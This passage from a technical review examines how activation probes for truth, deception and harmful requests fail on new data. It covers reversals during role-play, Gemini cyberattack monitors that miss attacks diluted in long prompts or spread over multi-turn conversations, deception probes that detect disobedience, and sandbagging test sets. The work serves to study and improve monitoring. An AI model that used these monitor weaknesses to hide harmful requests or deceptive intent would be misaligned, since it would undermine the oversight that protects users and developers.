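In the long conversations, Gemma's answers went wrong mainly on the questions where the probe reversed. (The consciousness set may be small, since as few as 22 questions could produce those percentages.) The identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", counted as generic, but accuracy on them also fell after Gemma played a god, so generic questions are not clearly separate from questions about the topic.

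After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question incorrectly, and the probe tended to score those incorrect answers as the factual ones. This is close to the worst case for anyone who wants to use the probe as a lie detector.

The effect of steering also depended on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer, where it predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". Without a conversation, pushing activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "no". After the consciousness conversation, it still worked as intended, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another. The experiment doesn't establish that the probe's own direction affects the answers, because that direction was fitted at a different token.

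### Wrong about truth, or right about the role?

If the probe is meant to detect truth, the chakra questions moved outside the region where it is valid during the conversation. But we could also say that it detects the answer that fits the role Gemma is playing, in which case it may have been right all along. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards the role-play explanation, citing the swings during the argument and the similar results for replayed and live conversations. They doubt that the model's knowledge or "beliefs" changed more fundamentally.

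The role description fits the probe trained without opposite-day examples well. Its readings reversed on opposite day and on the topics of the two conversations, where Gemma's answers also changed. The stronger probe is harder to describe this way, because it was trained to match the facts on opposite day rather than the answer that fitted the role.

The stronger probe could have ranked the factual answer higher in both settings without finding a general truth direction. Suppose that Gemma represents the fitting answer along a direction v in ordinary conversations and along a perpendicular direction u on opposite day. A probe with w = v − u then ranks the factual answer higher in both, because the minus sign undoes the reversal on opposite day. If Gemma also uses v in the chakra conversation, the probe ranks the answer that fits the role higher there, and so it reverses. This is only a possibility,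 but it would make the stronger probe another joint probe that combines separate directions, with no reason to work in a third setting.

A middle position is that the probe reads truth *given what the conversation has asserted*. Some dependence on context is desirable. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that a model should find "The children are wet" more likely after reading that four children are playing in water. The truth probes they trained on Llama 2 and OLMo models responded to such premises, but irrelevant text often changed their readings too. In Gemma's case, the argument between the two copies counts against this account, because the readings follow whichever side Gemma is playing, even though each side's claims stay in the context after the other side has replied.

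One way to separate the explanations is to train a new probe on conversations, with labels based on the facts, and test it on other conversations. The conversations would have to include roles whose claims are sometimes true and sometimes false, or the probe could succeed just by learning the opposite sign. If the new probe worked, Gemma would still be representing the truth during the role play, along a direction that the old probe missed. Similarly, Schouten and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which linear probes on short stories could detect both what the main character believed and what was actually true.

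Another way is to check whether the model relies on the false claims once it has made them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran this check on Llama 3.3 70B as it played 15 characters from the past. They used claims that each character would have believed but are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an aether. In a *challenge* test, they put a claim in the model's own turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a *generalisation* test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

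After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the model took on the character's identity 98% of the time. But it defended only 14% of the false claims when challenged, and reasoned consistently from 35%. Its truth-probe score for these claims rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, a narrow training that can make a model harmful in general. The resulting model defended 56% of the false claims and reasoned from 82%, and its probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

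These tests would favour the role-play explanation if, at the end of the chakra conversation, Gemma withdrew its claims when challenged and didn't reason from them elsewhere. Lampinen and colleagues ran a rough version by adding an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the conversation and the model criticises its own replies. The chakra margin moved much of the way back, though not above zero. But they measured it after the turn in which the model criticised the claims, so another change of role could explain the recovery.

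Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a prompt to play a character barely changed the truth readings, which seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. The results may differ because such a prompt makes the pretence explicit, as the science-fiction stories do, while no one in the chakra conversation says that the model is acting. The models and probes also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that explanation is right.

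### Instructions to deceive

A single instruction can also change the activations. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, judge statements as true or false. The instructions told the model to be truthful, told it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or didn't mention honesty. In all three conditions, linear probes on the activations at the last token before the answer could predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for, most accurately near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

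Long and colleagues infer that the factual information survives and that later layers reverse the output. The first claim is well supported, but they trained a separate probe for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is the correct one reversed, so a truth probe with its sign flipped does as well as a probe for the intended output. The accuracies therefore don't show whether the direction stays the same, which is what matters to someone who trained a probe on honest answers. Ordinary truth probes score near chance on expectation-inverted lying, which suggests that the direction may change.

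The models also didn't always follow the instruction to deceive. On affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the neutral instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, but on negated statements it fell only from 94% to 32%. Mistral 7B still judged 92% of affirmative statements correctly when told to deceive.

Long and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to compare the conditions. The truthful and neutral instructions produced nearly identical average features, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while the deceptive instruction produced quite different ones, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. A few features were active almost only under one instruction. Long and colleagues call these features deception-associated, but they might just respond to the word "dishonest" in the prompt, and the researchers did not intervene on them to test what they do.

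### Lies earlier in the conversation

A probe can also stop detecting a lie when nobody changes role or gives a new instruction. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) trained probes on plain statements and applied them to the last token of short chats. The probes worked well when the chat ended with the assistant's true or false claim, but very poorly when small talk followed the claim. The researchers had centred the activations for each format, so a shifted threshold can't be the cause.

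A probe that reads the last token may do worse in longer chats because that token carries less information about a claim farther back. Ending every chat with the same request, to judge whether the conversation contained lies, greatly improved transfer from short chats to longer ones. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit comes from ending every chat in the same way. Distance doesn't explain the reversals in Gemma, where the probe always read the token of the answer it was classifying.

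### Structure that forms in context

Lampinen and colleagues did not find the mechanism behind the reversals. Simpler experiments show that context can reorganise activations, and that old and new structure can coexist. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences in which each word was a grid neighbour of the previous one. With enough context, the words' average activations also formed a grid.

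They then put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The ring in calendar order stayed in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. Given enough context, the model's predictions still followed the scrambled order, so the most prominent structure in the activations did not determine the output. Similarly, a conversation might add a role-dependent direction without erasing a factual one.

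A structure that forms in context may also have little influence on what a model does. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, ran similar word sequences through four models, including Gemma 3 27B. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when the sequence was in their own turn. They struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a reply, although their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases. A change in a probe's reading is therefore not enough to show that the model relies on that change, even in the model that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

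It is unclear how far the word grids can explain the reversals. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that the path of activations through a text becomes straighter as context builds up in ordinary language and grid tasks, but not consistently when the context consists of worked examples of a task or of questions and answers. It concludes that models have no universal mechanism for adapting to context. So the mechanism that arranges words on a grid may differ from the one that reverses a truth probe's reading during a conversation about chakras.

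## How do probes for other concepts, and probes used as monitors, fare on new data?

Probes for some other concepts, like probes for truth, transfer in some tests and fail in others. In one 2026 study, probes for language learners' proficiency lost much of their performance on essays from a new source, but in another from that year, probes for grammaticality worked on kinds of error that were absent from their training data.

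### Language proficiency

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan gathered 6,049 essays by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay has a level on the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They trained five kinds of probe to predict the level from the activations of seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for search and comparison. They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. It penalises each error by the square of its distance in levels.

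The probes averaged 0.587 when tested on a random fifth of the essays held out from training, and 0.379 when tested on a whole held-out corpus. (The reported loss is 37.9%, but these averages imply 35%.) A baseline that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' lead over this baseline therefore shrank by about 70%, from 0.141 to 0.043.

A probe could predict levels fairly well on these corpora just by identifying which corpus an essay came from. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are at level A2 or B1, while 373 of the 488 essays in one English corpus are at B2 or above. This shortcut would not help on a new corpus. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that the probes relied on language and on topic, since exams often set the topic. They infer this from the drop in performance and the spread of the predictions, and did not test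 either cue separately.

The labels may also differ between corpora. Three raters graded the Arabic essays, 37 judges ranked the essays in one English corpus by comparing pairs, and the labels in one Portuguese corpus come from the course each student attended. If B1 means something different in each corpus, even a perfect representation of proficiency wouldn't predict all the labels.

More flexible probes did not solve the problem. A small neural network trained on the activations of Qwen3-8B had the best score on familiar corpora, 0.740, but scored only 0.473 on held-out corpora. A plain linear regression trained on the activations of a much smaller model had the best score on held-out corpora, 0.520.

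### Grammaticality

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained probes for grammaticality on sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Their main source was BLiMP, which has 67 datasets, each for one grammatical contrast. They trained a mass-mean probe on each of the 40 datasets with annotations marking the word where the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong, and tested each probe on all 40. They did this in 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher, and at least 5 points higher, than that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

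They read the activations at three places. At the token before the error, where neither sentence is yet ungrammatical, the probes detected nothing, as expected. At the error itself, probes were on average 14.0 points more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on (subject-verb agreement, for instance) than on other phenomena. At the final punctuation mark, this advantage was 6.6 points. Leaving out all tests on the phenomenon a probe was trained on lowered the share of successful probes by only about 4 points at the error and 2 at the final punctuation mark. The share varied much more between models, from 8% in the smallest to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B at the final punctuation mark.

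Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe trained to detect grammaticality might detect probability instead. To test this, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on ordinary test sentences, but average accuracy dropped by at most 3.2 points in any model. Only about 11% of the grammaticality probes worked on datasets about other properties, such as truth and plausibility.

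Transfer between languages was less consistent. Li and Kim applied probes trained on English to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In the Llama models, nearly as many of these probes succeeded as probes trained on the target language, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, far fewer did.

### What separates the two cases

The difference most likely comes from how the researchers built the training data. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair have almost the same words, and each pair adds one example to each class, so topic and length barely predict the label. In the essays, the language and the corpus both predict the level. In the two-coordinate example, the BLiMP pairs correspond to training with c independent of t, and the essays to training with c = t.

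Another result on essays fits this explanation. Jinwei Chi and colleagues, whose work Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan discuss, used probes to score essays on topics held out from training and reached a kappa of about 0.67. All their essays came from similar groups of American students. A probe for writing quality can therefore still work when only the topic is new, and differences in language, population or grading may have lowered performance on the nine corpora more than differences in topic did.

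The contrast is also smaller than it first appears, because the two studies use different standards. Li and Kim test whether a probe beats guessing by 5 points. The proficiency probes also beat chance on held-out corpora. In the five models with the strongest grammaticality signal, accuracy on English averaged only 66.6%, about 17 points above guessing, so a within-phenomenon advantage of 6.6 points is not small. Grammaticality seems to have a shared direction, but the mass-mean probe detects it only weakly.

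### Monitoring Gemini for cyberattacks

Transfer to new data matters more for monitoring a chatbot than for studying grammar, because a company can't choose its users' prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

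The training data contained short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts. All the test data came from different distributions. For the long tests, Kramár and colleagues put a short request before, after or inside large amounts of computer code, which made prompts of up to about a million tokens. In the multi-turn attacks, an innocent conversation gradually became malicious. Harmless prompts included ordinary coding requests and legitimate security questions, which can look a lot like attacks.

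A probe gives every token a score, so the designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores:

- The *mean* probe averages w·h over all tokens.
- The *exponential average* probe uses weights trained in the same way, but keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and takes the highest value that this average reaches.
- The *attention* probe passes the activations through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token.
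- *MultiMax* also uses the network, but takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds them up.
- The *rolling attention* probe computes attention-weighted averages in windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for their further experiments.

They chose each threshold using validation data that contained only short prompts, and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table gives error rates in per cent. The last row is for a prompted language model that reads the text.

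| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Exponential average (linear) | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 30.5 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
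| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The mean probe caught 86% of attacks in short prompts but missed almost every attack in long ones, because it averages scores over all the tokens. If each of an attack's 100 tokens scores +10 and each token of ordinary code scores −1, the attack alone has a mean of +10. With 900,000 tokens of code around it, the mean for the whole prompt is about −0.999, almost the same as for code alone.

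The exponential average probe missed only 1.7% of long attacks, even though it differs from the mean probe only in how it combines the scores. So w still responds to an attack inside a million tokens of code. The mean probe missed 99.1% because it averages the attack's scores with those of all the other tokens. That miss rate alone could not rule out that long inputs had moved the activations to a region where the direction no longer works.

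Taking a maximum has the opposite problem: a threshold that suits short prompts will flag too many long harmless ones. If harmless tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 on average, and the highest of 900,000 is about 4.8. Averaging over windows of ten tokens before taking the maximum cuts the standard deviation of the harmless scores to about 0.32, while an attack that fills a window keeps its full score. This is probably why the rolling attention probe misses few long attacks without raising many false alarms.

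Conversations remained hard even though the training data included them. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks. The exponential average probe missed far fewer, but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. (That test set may contain only 61 conversations, since all the percentages in its column are multiples of 1/61.) The prompted model also made many mistakes on conversations, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the task rather than the probes. No design did best on every kind of data.

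### High-stakes requests

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on requests generated by GPT-4o and tested it on six outside datasets: conversations from Anthropic (2,984 examples), prompts in several languages written to provoke harmful answers (1,513), conversations in which a model uses tools (734), medical transcripts (604), posts about mental health (540) and dialogues between doctors and patients (86). The average AUROC across the six was above 0.91. This is a success because most of the test data are human-written and none resemble the short synthetic requests used in training.

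The AUROC overstates how useful the probe would be on its own. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues tried. Half of their test examples are high-stakes, but such requests may be much rarer in practice. If one request in a thousand is high-stakes, then among 100,000 requests the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter, with a language model to examine the cases the probe can't classify confidently.

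The tests were also easier than deployment in two respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by matching GPT-4o's labels even where people would label the examples differently. This is less of a worry because GPT-4o's labels agreed substantially with human labels when the two were compared. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples with middling or uncertain ratings from the test sets, but a deployed probe has to score those too.

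Handwritten prompts showed that the probe relied partly on particular words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases like "responsible money laundering" could make it miss a serious request. It also gave a request for help harassing people a lower score when a Barcelona holiday plan came first, which resembles the dilution in Gemini's long prompts.

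### Strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is being deceptive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which reuses their design, describes the training pairs. The system prompt tells the model that it is an honest assistant in one version and a deceptive one in the other. The user then asks for a fact, and the assistant begins a true answer. The text stops five words before the end of the answer, so the sentence could still become true or false. The probe uses only the activations on the assistant's words, which are identical in both versions, so any difference in those activations comes from the instruction. The researchers hoped that this difference represents the intention to deceive.

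In their tests, the model has a reason to deceive. In one, it plays a trader who has used insider information and must report to a manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. *Probing and Steering* reports that logistic regression was the best of their methods at telling deceptive responses from unrelated conversations. Similar test sets in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) contain 371 role-playing examples, 624 about insider trading and 1,000 about deliberate underperformance.

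von Klinski and colleagues retested three of the probes on the same Llama model. The first uses the pairs described above. The second uses scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie or to tell the truth. The third takes the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" after a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" The table gives the AUROC for ranking factually correct answers above false ones.

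| Test | Honest and deceptive instructions | Role-play scenarios | One question |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers by a character, correct ones by the default assistant | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.196 |
| Both answers placed after the character's prompt | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.655 |
| False answer more probable | 0.399 | 0.720 | 0.643 |
| False answer obeys a formatting instruction | 0.170 | 0.393 | 0.956 |

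Once the prompt no longer revealed the label, the probe trained on instructions fell below chance. In the last test, for example, the prompt is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers compared are "(13)" and "[11]". The probe usually ranked the false but correctly formatted answer as more honest.

The training pairs may explain this. When a prompt tells the model to be deceptive, a sentence that looks true disobeys the instruction, so disobedience coincides with the label "deceptive". A probe trained on these pairs can detect disobedience instead of deception. The third probe's sign is also a problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reversed it because that worked better on their data, but the reversed probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round on the first test.

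These results are stronger evidence against using the probes as general lie detectors than against the original claim. von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther as instructed is lying, although it isn't strategically misleading anyone, so a probe for strategic deception might reasonably not flag it.

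Kretschmar and colleagues tested the same family of probes on Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, which is closer to what the probes are meant to detect. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the probes can fail to generalise on this benchmark too.

### A new model instead of new data

A probe's inputs can also stay the same while the model changes. Developers often train a base model further after releasing it, and anyone monitoring it would like to keep using the old probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether old probes still work after such training, using four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Each has a chat version from its own developer and a *distilled* version from DeepSeek, which trained the base model further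 on reasoning texts from its stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). He then applied each base model's probe unchanged to the model's two later versions. The AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the later versions, even though the direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

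A short calculation shows why such a rotation lowers AUROC only slightly. Suppose safe and unsafe activations form two round normal clouds of equal spread, with their means d standard deviations apart. The best probe points along the line between the means and has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2). Along a probe at an angle θ to that line, the means are only d cos θ apart, so its AUROC is Φ(d cos θ/√2). In the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe reached 0.930, which gives d = 2.09. The direction had rotated by 35.1°, so the separation along the old probe should be 1.71, giving an AUROC of 0.886. The old probe actually reached 0.897.

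In all four distilled models, the old probe kept more of the separation than the angle predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's weights and so doesn't affect its score. Directions he built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt is long, rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation isn't specific to harmfulness.

A new dataset did far more damage than a new model. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the base models themselves, the AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, a loss of 0.09 to 0.24. Moving from the base model to a later version on these prompts cost at most 0.015. (The harmless OR-Bench prompts were selected for sounding harmful, so this drop reflects a harder test as well as a new one.)

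The threshold transferred even less well. When set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.640 on OR-Bench, just 0.03 below the weakest probe. Tsatsos cites a similar result from Cheng Wang and colleagues, whose probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and phrasing, did no better than classifiers that count words, and failed on new data.

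Tsatsos gave the chat models prompts without their usual chat formatting. In practice, a change of version would often come with a change of format, which could move the activations further. His results also cover only one concept and one method of distillation. Ying and colleagues found that chat training weakens the transfer of probes from other kinds of truth to sycophantic lying. His results don't contradict this, because they trained new probes on each version and tested them on a different kind of statement.

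When a probe fails on a fine-tuned model, the information it detected may still be there, but along a different direction. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, without losing performance on the task. They can then recompute the direction for the fine-tuned model by running the same texts through it and summing the new activations with the old weights. If fine-tuning has rotated the space, the recomputed direction rotates with it. They find that such simple transformations partly explain poor transfer in some cases, and that the structure of the space changes less than other methods indicate.

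Probes seem to transfer better between models that share a base model. Tsatsos cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that directions for detecting deliberately backdoored models carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar limit for probes that detect which steps in a model's reasoning are important. On one dataset, these probes were 77% to 81% accurate on the model they were trained on, but only 50% to 69% accurate on other models' activations, even after the researchers had aligned the activation spaces.

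## How can one test where a probe holds?

Many of the probes that failed on new data had scored well on held-out examples from their training source. The early-layer probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for example, did so but inverted on negated statements. Finding where a probe holds therefore requires other tests too, and most of them need labelled examples from outside the training source.

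### Held-out data from the same source

Suppose a probe classifies 190 of 200 held-out items correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, with a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/200) = 0.015, so the usual 95% margin is about 3 points either way. This margin accounts only for the chance selection of those 200 items for the test set. With 20,000 items it would shrink to 0.3 points, but we still wouldn't know how accurate the probe is on items from another source.

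We would also know little about how the probe does on rare kinds of items from the same source. If 1% of the items contain a double negation, a random test set of 200 has two of them on average, and 13% of such test sets have none. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on double negations is below 5%, the probe must classify 59 of them without a mistake (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05), and finding that many takes about 5,900 random draws.

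Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorem on the data needed to check small regions has the same basis. They count how many local explanations err more often than a set tolerance, because an overall average can't distinguish an explainer that is terrible in a few places from one mediocre everywhere. Their auditor sees only a random sample of inputs and outputs, and they suggest that more access to the model could remove the obstacle. Someone who has the model can, for example, write 59 double negations and run them.

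### Control tasks

A probe with many free weights may also score well because it has memorised its training items. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

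| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it was also far better at memorising, so the gain is poor evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a non-linear form. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

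That explanation points to a weakness in the method, because if the activations record the word, some of the control accuracy comes from them and not from the probe's capacity to memorise. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem. It reached 74.5% on random tags and was the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the study's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

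The more serious limit for locality is that the real task and the control task use the same sentences. In the two-coordinate example, a probe has two weights and a threshold, so it can't memorise random labels for thousands of examples and would score about 50% on them. The probe trained where c = t is 98.7% accurate on its real task, so its selectivity is nearly 49 points, yet it is right only 9% of the time where c = −t.

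One can adapt control tasks to test whether a probe relies only on a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether *patching* them would succeed. Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. It succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels, which only position could help predict. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore doesn't explain their scores, although another correlate might.

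### The train-by-test matrix

A more direct test is to train a probe on each of several datasets and score every probe on every dataset. A probe's score on its own dataset repeats the held-out test, and its scores on the others measure how well it transfers.

When a probe scores low on a dataset it wasn't trained on, two other probes' scores on that dataset make the result easier to interpret. If a probe trained on the target dataset also scores low, the concept may not be linearly readable there. If it scores high, the information is available and the transferred probe missed it. A probe trained on all the datasets together can then show whether one direction would have worked for all of them, as it did for Ying and colleagues.

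High scores need more care, because datasets in one study often share an author, a format or a generator. Ying and colleagues had Gemini write four of their five truth datasets, so cues in its wording could help a probe transfer between them. They also chose the layer, probe type and penalty that gave the best average transfer among the truth types, so those transfer scores are somewhat inflated. The two lying datasets played no part in that choice, so it can't have inflated their scores in the same way.

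### Leaving out one domain at a time

Someone with many datasets will usually want to train a probe on all of them, which leaves none for a transfer test. The standard solution is to hold out one domain, train on the rest, test on the held-out domain, and repeat this for each domain.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on datasets left out of training, using 29 datasets and 168,440 examples on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best design, an attention probe, averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. The ranking of designs also varied between datasets. On InjecAgent, the linear probe caught the largest share of positive examples and the MultiMax probe the smallest, although more flexible designs did better overall.

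The number of examples makes this result look more precise than it is. The average AUROC covers only the seven datasets that contain both classes, and for a claim about new domains, the relevant sample size is the number of domains. If a probe had passed on all seven, and they were a random sample of the domains where it might be used, it could still fail on up to 35% of those domains, at 95% confidence. With 29 passes out of 29, the limit would be about 10%. These limits are optimistic because researchers don't choose their datasets at random.

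What counts as a domain also matters. If one leaves out TriviaQA but trains on NQ, the training data still include factual recall questions of much the same kind, and Azizian and colleagues found that probes transfer well between the two datasets. To test transfer to a new kind of task, one would have to leave out both.

### Reversing a suspected correlate

The most informative test of whether a probe relies on a suspected correlate uses examples in which the correlate has the opposite relation to the concept. Few examples are needed, since on 20 with c = −t, the (1, 2) probe would get about 2 right and the (1, 0) probe about 17.

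Sometimes the held-out data already contain examples where c and t differ. If c = t in 90% of the data, the (1, 0.66) probe has an overall accuracy of 91.5% but an accuracy of only 39.7% on the other tenth. Scoring the two groups separately shows this difference, but it requires labels for c. With 200 held-out items, the smaller group has only about 20 and the margin of error on its accuracy is about 21 points, so it is worth collecting more examples of this kind.

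The test can't find a correlate that nobody has thought of, and reversing one property without changing others is hard. For example, adding "not" to a sentence makes it longer and changes what the model has to compute, so if a probe fails on negated sentences, one can't tell which of these changes caused the failure.

### What the covariance-weighted cosine measures

The tests so far measure transfer without explaining it. The covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, relates transfer to the probes' directions. Let w_A be the transferred probe and w_B a reference probe trained on the target data, and let those data have mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance between the two probes' scores is

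E[ (w_A·(h − μ)) (w_B·(h − μ)) ] = w_Aᵀ E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ] w_B = w_AᵀΣw_B.

By the same argument, the variances of the scores are w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B. The weighted cosine is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it equals the ordinary correlation between the scores. If the reference probe ranks the target examples well and the other probe's scores are highly correlated with the reference probe's scores, the other probe must rank them well too.

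*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* derives how close this relation is. Let s be the distance between the two classes' average scores, in within-class standard deviations. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). If the classes are also equally common, and the best possible reference probe is used and separates them very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²).

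| Separation s | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.08 | −0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Both quantities flatten out as s grows, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line, bending only where the AUROC is close to 0 or 1. In the two-coordinate example, the best probe where c = −t is (1, −2). The (1, 2) probe has a weighted cosine of −0.88 with it and an AUROC of 0.03, while the (1, 0) probe has a weighted cosine of 0.77 and an AUROC of 0.92. The plain cosines, −0.60 and 0.45, have the right signs but understate how closely the probes' scores are related.

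This is why the weighted cosine explained nearly all the variance in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98) in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The later study extended the test to 24 datasets about truth, gender and general language tasks, using three models and several layers. The weighted cosine's R² was above 0.93 in every case, while the plain cosine's fell as low as 0.06.

The relation weakens when its assumptions fail. On the truth data, R² dropped to 0.79 when the reference probes were difference-of-means probes, and to 0.83 when Σ included only the variation within each class. In simulations with very unequal class sizes, R² was 0.84.

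The cosine is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for predicting one, because the reference probe needs labelled target data. The study suggests finding the reference direction without labels, for instance with contrast-consistent search. That would help only if the search found the concept, and it did not when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA-30B.

### Tests without target labels

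When there are no labels for the new data, one can still check whether the new activations resemble the training activations. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ and Σ are now the mean and covariance of the training activations. It counts a step as large if the training activations vary little in that direction.

In the two-coordinate example with c = t, the training activations have mean (0, 0) and a covariance matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 5). If c changes to −t, the true statements are centred on (1, −2). For that point,

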